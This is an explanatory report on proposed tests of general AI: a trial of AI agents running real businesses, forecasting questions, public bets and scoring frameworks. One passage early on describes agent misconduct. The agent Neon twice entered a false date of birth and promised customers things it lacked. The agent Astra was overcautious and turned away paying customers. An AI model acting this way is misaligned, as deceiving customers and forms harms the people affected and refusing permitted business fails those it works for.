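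Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, whereas a typical business run by people manages about 4%. At 4%, with the same spending, its revenue would have been about $1,640, which would have cut its average loss from $203 to about $14 per business and put it in first place. This calculation is rough, because extra orders would bring extra costs and 11 sales are too few to measure a conversion rate well. But it suggests that better web pages or better-chosen advertisements might have brought Fable's businesses close to breaking even, not counting the cost of the model.

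Astra failed by being too cautious, and Neon failed in nearly the opposite way. Astra's advertising budget averaged only $65 per business, it wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for the companies it ran, and it applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Neon did tasks itself that the others passed to a human, but it twice entered a false date of birth on a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have.

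### Why the model that sold nothing came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and this ranking rewards inaction whenever the available businesses lose money. If an agent spends s dollars and earns r dollars of revenue for each dollar spent, then

profit = s(r − 1)

Fable earned back 41 cents for each dollar it spent. When an agent earns back less than a dollar per dollar spent, its best possible profit is zero, which it gets by spending nothing. All three models lost money, so a program that spent nothing would have beaten them.

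Keeping the money can be the right decision when the only opportunities are bad. Andon Labs credited Astra with working out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, but added that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra hadn't advertised enough to know whether anyone would buy its products.

The ranking is also uncertain. Individual businesses lost between $18 and $503, and with only five per model, the $113 gap between Astra's average and Fable's could easily be due to chance. The difference in sales is somewhat better evidence. If all 15 businesses had been equally likely to be among the five that sold something, there would be about a 5% chance that four of those five belonged to the same model.

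Suleyman's target of $1 million doesn't reward inaction, because an agent that does nothing ends with $100,000 and fails, but it does reward reckless bets. Measuring growth on a logarithmic scale doesn't help with agents that can't yet make a profit, since an idle agent scores 0 and every agent that loses money scores less. For these agents, revenue per dollar spent is a more useful partial score. It puts Fable well ahead of Neon and gives Astra no credit for caution. Organisers would need to set a minimum for spending, or an agent could score well by making one lucky sale with its first dollar and stopping.

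### How far this is from Suleyman's test

Despite its name, Make Me a Million-Bench is a much smaller and shorter trial than the one Suleyman described.

| | Suleyman's test | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | $1,000 per business |
| Time allowed | "A few months" | 77 hours |
| Product | Goods that the AI has manufactured and shipped | Anything it can deliver within 24 hours and a chatbot can't replace |
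| Where it sells | A retail web platform | Its own website |
| Human help | People approve some steps, open the account and sign | None in principle |
| Success | $1 million | Highest average profit |
| Number of tries | Not stated | Five businesses per model |

The delivery rule excludes most of what Suleyman wanted to test, because no agent can design a product, find a factory and have the goods made in a day. The agents mostly offered documents, designs and small services. The rule is understandable because Andon Labs' trial lasted just over three days, but the result shows little about how agents would deal with manufacturers.

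Time probably mattered more than money. Six months is about 57 times as long as 77 hours, enough for a seller to test dozens of advertisements, drop the bad ones and wait for satisfied customers to return. A larger budget would help too, because at the $112 per sale that *Rescheck Desk* paid, $1,000 buys about nine sales, too few to learn much from. The season was also unusual, and one of Fable's businesses, *Santa Picked Up*, would probably have had less demand in March.

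The rule on human help needs to be clearer. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it. Readers need to know which of those requests a person carried out before they can compare Astra with Neon, which did more by itself.

Andon Labs would also learn more by running the trial with people. The 4% conversion rate is a useful comparison, but it comes from established businesses. If fifteen human founders had $1,000 each and 77 hours, most might well lose money too. Without that comparison, the trial shows that these agents didn't make a profit, but not how they compare with human beginners.

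### Other evidence and claims of a pass

Trading contests, in which models invest real money in shares or cryptocurrencies, provide little evidence about Suleyman's test, which requires a model to sell on a retail platform. A trader doesn't need to design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer or persuade a customer. Borrowing also makes large gains a matter of luck. With a position worth 20 times its stake, a model multiplies its money by ten if the price rises by 45% and loses everything if the price falls by 5% first. The contests can still show whether a model follows its own rules on risk.

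A company with one human founder and extensive use of AI is closer to the task, but it doesn't isolate what the AI can do. The founder may have chosen the idea, noticed that an advertisement wasn't working, or already known the first ten customers. Even if such a company made $1 million, it could count only if its owner published a log of who made each decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that the researcher Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. The request suits Suleyman's test, but a business can be profitable while making only a few dollars, far short of $1 million.

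The start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run most of it (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). The AI, which Skyfall first tried on the computer game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would gradually do less.

Buying a company and having an agent run it could show whether the agent can keep a real business healthy for months. It would be weak evidence of a pass, because the company would already have a product, a reputation and paying customers, and might have grown anyway. A single purchase would also be only one trial. Skyfall could make the result more convincing by buying several similar companies and leaving some of them to their human managers.

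As of early December 2026, there is no credible claim that an AI has passed Suleyman's test. In February he expected one to pass by the end of the year. Andon Labs concluded from its 15 businesses that the best models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves, although they are getting close. Fable's results give this some support if "close" means breaking even, but not if it means multiplying the money by ten, as Suleyman's test requires.

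### Why simulated gains have not become real profit

The main difference is probably that Vending-Bench provides the customers. People walk past the simulated vending machine every day, and the simulation decides how many of them buy, depending largely on the price. The agent has to negotiate well, keep the machine stocked and keep track of what it is doing over a simulated year. Those are real skills, and models have clearly improved at them. But the agent never has to make people aware of its business, which is roughly where the seven agents that attracted 11 visitors in total failed.

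Project Vend fits this explanation. It used real money and real goods, but it had an office full of customers, and by Petersson's account it eventually did well. The agents that lost money had to attract strangers through advertisements or emails. Finding people who want something and reaching them cheaply seems harder than handling real money.

The trials differ in other ways, so this isn't certain. The vending business runs for a year, while the real start-ups ran for between one and just over three days, when many good businesses would still be losing money. Vending-Bench also tells the agent what kind of business to run, while the agents in MMM-Bench had to think of one. A six-month version of MMM-Bench would help separate these explanations, because lack of time would no longer be a good explanation if the agents still spent more on each sale than they earned from it after months.

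Real competitors also react to what an agent does, whereas a model running the only machine in Vending-Bench can keep selling cola at a good price once it finds one. Customers can increasingly use their own AI to make what an agent can make entirely by itself, such as a translation or a printed programme. Andon Labs had to forbid products that a chatbot could supply. Even without such a rule, few people will pay $169 for a document once they realise they could have had it for almost nothing.

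## Forecasting questions and bets with written rules

Unlike most people who propose tests of general AI, people who bet money on the outcome and forecasting websites that score their members' accuracy have to announce a result. They therefore have to write down beforehand what counts as a pass and who decides.

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts into one date or probability, hosts two questions about general AI. Each has four conditions, and a single AI system must meet all of them.

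### The weaker Metaculus question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the easier of the two questions in January 2020.

| Condition | Pass mark | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Passed in other formats; the contest no longer runs |
| Language puzzles | 90% on Winogrande or a similar set | Specially trained models had passed by 2022 |
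| School mathematics | 75th percentile on the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score passed in 2023; training limit unverified |
| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | No qualifying run known |

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on LessWrong, calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with a judge who is trying to expose the machine. An ordinary chatbot would fail by answering obscure questions to which most people would say "no idea". The post expected developers to fix this fairly easily with extra training or a better prompt, and GPT-4.5 did later pass a Turing test when given a persona and fail without one. By then there was no silver medal to win. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver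 medal*, as "Ambiguous".

Winogrande consists of sentences that require some common sense to interpret. In a well-known example of the type, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too big, and the system has to work out what "it" refers to. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, just below the pass mark. A current model could probably pass, but developers have since moved on to harder tests and have little reason to publish a Winogrande score.

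The mathematics condition is hard to satisfy as written, even though AI now proves famous theorems and few people doubt that it can do school mathematics. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish their training data. To satisfy the rule, someone might have to train a large model with the exams filtered out, at great expense.

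In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, a player must make a long series of correct moves to earn the first points. At 60 frames a second, the 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the 200 million on which researchers usually let a program train for an Atari game. Go-Explore, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, found more than 24 rooms in 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play. A language model has an advantage because it has probably read guides to the game, and the rule limits only the hours of play. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of play and was still open in November 2025.

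### The stronger question

The harder question dates from August 2020. A copy on Manifold, where people bet with play money, gives the full rules under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Condition | Pass mark | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Two hours with judges who try to expose the machine, using text, images and audio | No trial in this format known |
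| Model car | A robot assembles a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No demonstration known |
| Knowledge exam | An average of 90% across all subjects, and at least 75% in each | Average passed in 2024; the minimum is doubtful |
| Programming | 90% on interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, counting only the first answer | No qualifying score known |

The longest Turing test games described so far lasted 100 minutes and used only text. Robots have assembled IKEA furniture after engineers prepared them for that particular product, which falls short of assembling a detailed model car. The rules allow the robot any hands and tools that suit the job, so the condition tests its ability to read instructions and control its movements.

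The knowledge exam, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The minimum of 75% in each subject may be harder to meet than the required average of 90%. Researchers who rechecked some of the exam in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If enough of the official answers are wrong, a system will pass if it has memorised the answer key but will fall below 75% if it answers every virology question correctly.

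A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the car, so a team could film many attempts and publish only the one that worked.

There are three ways to settle the question. A system can meet every condition in a demonstration, its developers can make a credible and confident statement that it could, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The second way settles the question even if nobody wants to organise a demonstration, but it relies on the word of a company that would benefit from being first.

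### One system for everything

Both questions require a single "unified" system, to guard against a "big switch" between separate programs. In Manifold's copy of the rules, a unified system can, for example, explain its reasoning on the exam, or report its progress and identify parts while it builds the car. A controller that merely passes the assembly task to a separate program couldn't report progress or identify parts in this way.

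The rule works well for screening out the crudest bundles of subsystems, but it is harder to apply to HomeBody, the Stanford and Caltech system in which a language model chose among a robot's existing skills. The model could probably describe what the robot was doing and name the objects in front of it, as the examples require. But separate software moved the robot's arms, and the rules exclude a set of specialised subsystems "cobbled together". Sensible judges could disagree about whether such a system qualifies, even if it had built the car.

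The unified rule also means that successes by different systems can't be combined. The score on Winogrande came from models trained for that test, and Go-Explore could play games but not hold a conversation. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave this restriction and *Montezuma's Revenge* as the two reasons for betting against.

Some people think the stronger question is still too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a model unable to develop truly new abilities might meet all four conditions. The market stood at 76% for "too weak", though only seven people had traded on it. The worry is reasonable, because developers know three of the conditions in detail and can train for them. The adversarial conversation is harder to train for, since judges can ask about anything for two hours.

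### Forecast dates that moved back

When the Manifold market on "weak AGI" opened, Metaculus members expected the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) to resolve on October 18, 2025. By August 2025, their median forecast was April 19, 2027. When the original date arrived in October, the forecast was October 17, 2027, still two years away.

The median forecast for the stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also moved later. It was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by October, when the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2028 to 2045. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on March 15, 2026 shows September 2032.

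AI improved a great deal over the same period, so these dates are better read as forecasts of when somebody will announce a system that satisfies a particular list, not simply of how capable AI will be. A model can get much better at mathematics without getting any closer to assembling a Ferrari, and the assembly task counts as much as the exam.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected general AI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

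- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Marcus added in 2024 that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". He adapted the list from one that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus.

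Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge in *Fortune* with the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa, who had matched his stake. Within a week other backers had raised the total to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply, so there was never a bet. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and Musk again didn't reply.

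### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, they published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

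Four of the tasks come from the offer to Musk. The two men dropped cooking so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics. A panel they both accept will decide the outcome, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task to some degree, on the grounds that people also have to study films before they can write a good screenplay.

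The table gives the closest evidence for each task. No one appears to have tried any of them under the bet's exact terms.

| Task | Closest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | No comparable trial |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | People struggled to tell GPT-5's answers about short stories from human ones |
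| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions | Good results on GDPval's research and writing tasks |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | No comparable trial |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | 75.5% on APEX-Agents, which includes corporate law |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Half of METR's software tasks that take a person 27 hours |
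| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No comparable trial |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No comparable trial |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Convert proofs into a form that a computer can check | A computer-checked version of that proof |

The last task looks closest to a pass. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The bet's task is less spectacular but broader, since it requires converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into computer-checkable form. Marcus and Brundage made the task easier after a mathematician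 objected to the original wording, so the papers may rely only on results that are already in the formal libraries or that need little extra reading.

All 20 conversions have to succeed. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper would convert all 20 only 36% of the time if it had one attempt at each. But Lean rejects faulty proofs, so the system can find its failures and try again. Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means the same as the one in the paper, because Lean can't.

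The programming task has no such safeguard. If a system averages one mistake per 10,000 lines, and the mistakes are independent, a 10,000-line program has a 37% chance of containing none. To raise that chance to 90%, the system would have to average one mistake in about 95,000 lines. Few human teams could meet that standard, and even if a program did, testing could hardly prove that it had no bugs.

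Video games may also be an obstacle for AI. In November 2025, Metaculus members did not expect an agent to win the puzzle game *Portal 2* on its first run until May 2029, well after the bet's deadline, according to forecasts listed beside the site's *Montezuma's Revenge* question. General models have improved since that forecast, however.

The panel judging the Nobel task must assess credit as well as quality, because AI must make the discovery "with little or no human involvement". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his colleagues had been making rapid progress on the problem with the help of several AI models, and a bitter dispute followed. The panel would have to decide how much of such a result to credit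 to the AI, whether answering an old question can be "paradigm-shifting", and whether mathematics counts as science for this task.

### How each side sees the score

Marcus thinks he is comfortably ahead. At the end of 2025 he wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number at "approximately zero" on September 2, 2026, and said that making things up is still a weakness of machines.

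Marcus's figure of zero is defensible as a count of confirmed passes, but it is probably too low as a guide to the bet, because the panel will ask what AI could do at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone has shown it. Marcus was also writing more than two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The tasks on novels, obituaries, legal briefs and formal proofs all seem within reach by the end of 2027, though an AI could still fail any of them by inventing or misreading too much.

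Brundage risked $20,000 to win $2,000, a bet that breaks even only if he wins 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time. The money goes to charity, so he may not have calculated it this way, but Marcus and Brundage write that the odds reflect his strong confidence.

That was a lot of confidence for these terms. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Brundage can win only if AI produces a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery, because there are only seven other tasks. Even if AI were certain to complete those seven, and the other three were independent and equally likely, each would need a 55% chance for Brundage's overall chance to reach 91%.

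In a passage reproduced in *Miles Brundage*, the same blogger complains that Brundage let Marcus off too easily, and worries that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but narrowly fail to write the prize-winning book, letting Marcus claim a victory over the optimists. That could happen only if AI also failed at something else, because a system that failed at both the books and the screenplays could still win the bet for Brundage by doing the other eight tasks.

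A reader raised a better objection under the original announcement. Hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so an AI could do the full range of ordinary intellectual work and still pass fewer than the eight tasks the bet requires. Falling short would therefore be weak evidence against general AI, even though passing eight would be good evidence for it.

In January 2025, forecasters thought Marcus would win this bet but would have lost the one he offered Musk. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him an 83% chance. On a related question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that before 2030 AI would achieve more than two of the tasks he had proposed to Musk. The forecasts are compatible because the offer to Musk allowed two more years and required three successes instead of eight, none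 of which had to be worthy of a prize.

### Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The site Long Bets hosts the wager, which has detailed rules, and the $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity.

Three judges each interview the machine and three people by typed conversation, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

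Even a machine that the judges couldn't tell from the people could easily fail the ranking rule in a single session. It would finish in the top two of the four about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour.

The Turing tests that machines passed in 2026 don't settle this bet, because the conversations were shorter and the judges didn't rank the participants. No one appears to have held a session under the agreed rules. If no one does before the end of 2029, Kurzweil could lose even if he is right about the machines.

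### When nobody runs the test

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who expected slower progress, had a similar difficulty with a bet that relied on named benchmarks. They offered even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by January 1, 2026, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. One event was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU. Barnett later expected to lose unless people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks, in which case he could have won even if he was wrong about AI.

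If a forecasting question names a benchmark in advance, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. By the time the question resolves, the benchmark may be too easy to interest anyone and too widely copied to trust. Replacing it with new problems would make the result more informative, but people who had already bet on the old wording might feel cheated.

Precise wording doesn't always prevent arguments. Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes a forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the forecaster, a METR researcher, thought the forecast had clearly been wrong, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous.

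Vaguer rules are worse. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" depended on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and one would-be trader refused to bet because he considered the experts biased. Marcus and Brundage disagree about how near general AI is, but they agree in writing that an AI completing eight of their tasks would be strong evidence of it. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about smaller questions that people can check, such as whether a model can follow the plot of a new film.

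Their bet also covers tasks that nobody has tried. The panel may count such a task as done if it is technically feasible at a modest cost, which the bettors suggest means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This prevents Marcus from winning merely because no company saw a market for a task such as writing obituaries with AI. But attempting all ten tasks could cost $10 million and take about two person-years, while the bet is worth $20,000 at most. If nobody makes the attempt, the judges will have to estimate whether it would have worked, and people with different views about AI will reach different estimates.

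Some of the attempts would cost far less than the limit. The panel could show several models a film in its opening week, before they could have read about it, and ask the models and people leaving the cinema the same questions.

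## Tests of separate abilities and of original discovery

Psychologists measure a person's intelligence by combining the results of many short tests of memory, reasoning, vocabulary and other abilities, rather than by setting a single difficult task such as writing a prize-winning book. Several groups have proposed scoring AI in the same way, which would give a partial score from the start and show what a system still can't do.

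### Fourteen areas of competence

Adams and colleagues outlined an early version in 2012. Their list has 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, learning, planning, emotion, social interaction and physical action. They would consider success in 25% of the areas interesting progress, 50% very substantial progress, and 90% almost the goal.

With 14 areas, 90% means 13, so a system could lack one area completely and still count as nearly finished. A system with no grasp of emotion might do most office work, but one that couldn't learn would struggle in any new job. Adams and colleagues conceded that their list was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general AI. They also left the measurements for each task to later work, so two teams could disagree about how many areas the same system covered.

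### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Gary Marcus and colleagues, defines a general AI as one with at least the range and level of mental skills of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems against this standard from 0% to 100%.

The score is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to correlate. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that one version has 16 broad abilities and that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors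 and motors.

Each of the ten remaining domains is worth 10 points.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
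| Working memory | Watch a long film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text quickly or react to a signal | 3 | 3 |
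| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the adaptation point, which requires working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback alone.

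Each domain is capped at ten points. GPT-5 already had all ten in mathematics in 2025, so the famous theorems that AI proved in 2026 could not raise the score. The cap suits a test of breadth, because a developer can't make up for poor vision with better mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately describe tasks rather than tie the score to a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. A grader can reword questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers, and can replace a benchmark once developers have trained on it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different scores as a result. If one grader gives a system 93% and another gives it 100%, no official judge decides whether general AI has been achieved.

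### What GPT-5 lacked, and the missing scores for 2026

GPT-5 lost 43 points, ten of them for long-term memory storage. Developers fix a model's internal settings when training ends, so it doesn't keep learning from its users as an employee would. It can reread a long conversation or a file of notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the lack of a real long-term memory. They think rereading won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

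Many of the other losses involved seeing and hearing. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, up from 43.8% for the older GPT-4o but below the human average of 88.9%. On a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. This suggests that the models could often reason well enough but didn't see the puzzle properly.

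Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought would require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

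No 2026 model appears to have an official score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used scores from the 2025 paper.

After Nvidia's chief executive declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the published benchmark results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover.

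Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a grader's choices could matter. The benchmark is relevant to reasoning and adaptation because an agent has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A grader who wants to test the model without outside support might use the first figure, while an employer would care more about the second. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove general AI.

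### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, whereas a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Neither number describes well a system that would be extremely capable for an afternoon but would have to be told everything again the next morning.

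Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, so a score should penalise imbalance. Instead of choosing one average, he uses a whole family of them. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, then

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it is the stricter harmonic mean. Fourati's final score averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, though he gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%.

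In this formula, a single zero reduces every average with p at or below 0 to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor equivalent to 0.0001%. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. Raising the floor to 1% also lifts GPT-5's final score from 24% to about 36%, although no memory test could distinguish a system with 0.0001% of human ability from one with 1%.

The measure is also extremely sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. He considers this sensitivity an advantage, since fixing a bottleneck can improve a whole system. However, one moderate improvement could also remove most of the apparent distance to general AI.

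Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the benchmark covers only one kind of reasoning and its percentages are not on the same scale as his.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that debates about general AI have mostly ignored this research, though Hendrycks and colleagues drew on it. Because human abilities tend to go together, an average score describes a typical person better than it describes a model with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

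Hendrycks and colleagues don't appear to have replied to Fourati, but they had already conceded his main point in their paper. They give the same example of a system that scores 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

They also acknowledge that equal weights are one of several reasonable choices. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If it counted for nothing, GPT-5 would score 63%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a chatbot with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the list of domains is based on the theory, but researchers still choose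 the weights, the memory conditions and how to combine the scores.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

A list without a total can avoid the averaging problem. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They criticise earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people.

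Their list has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The evaluation has three stages. First, the system attempts a range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private so developers can't train on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty.

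These percentages are easier to interpret than points. Beating 60% of adults at memory tasks has a clear meaning, but a memory score of 60% could mean many things.

Burnell and colleagues don't set a pass mark for general AI, but they say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Many capable people would fall below the median in at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the true share would be larger.

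A much stricter profile requires the system to reach the 99th percentile in every faculty. In a sample of 1,000 people, only the top ten would determine that mark in each faculty, so evaluators would need a large sample to measure it well. Burnell and colleagues also mention a somewhat stronger test, which requires the system to match or beat the best human score in every faculty, but they warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

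No real system has a published profile yet, and the examples in the paper are hypothetical. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, published the day after the date on the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced that Google was launching a public competition to write the missing tests.

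Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. This is practical, but it makes it harder to rule out that the system is a bundle of narrow programs. They compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

They left creativity off the list because it is hard to score. Researchers often define a creative product as both new and good, but the newer something is, the harder it is for judges to agree on whether it is good. The Hendrycks score includes tasks such as listing uses for a pencil, which is very different from discovering a law of physics.

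### The Einstein test

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of discovery that avoids this difficulty, because the right answer is already known. In February 2026 he suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could independently arrive at a breakthrough like general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein reached in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, as translated in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

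Demis Hassabis said in an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, that his benchmark for general AI had always included the ability of systems "to invent their own hypotheses".

| What the test must fix | What Hassabis proposed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The system tested | An AI trained only on knowledge up to 1911 | Whether developers may refine it with modern examples |
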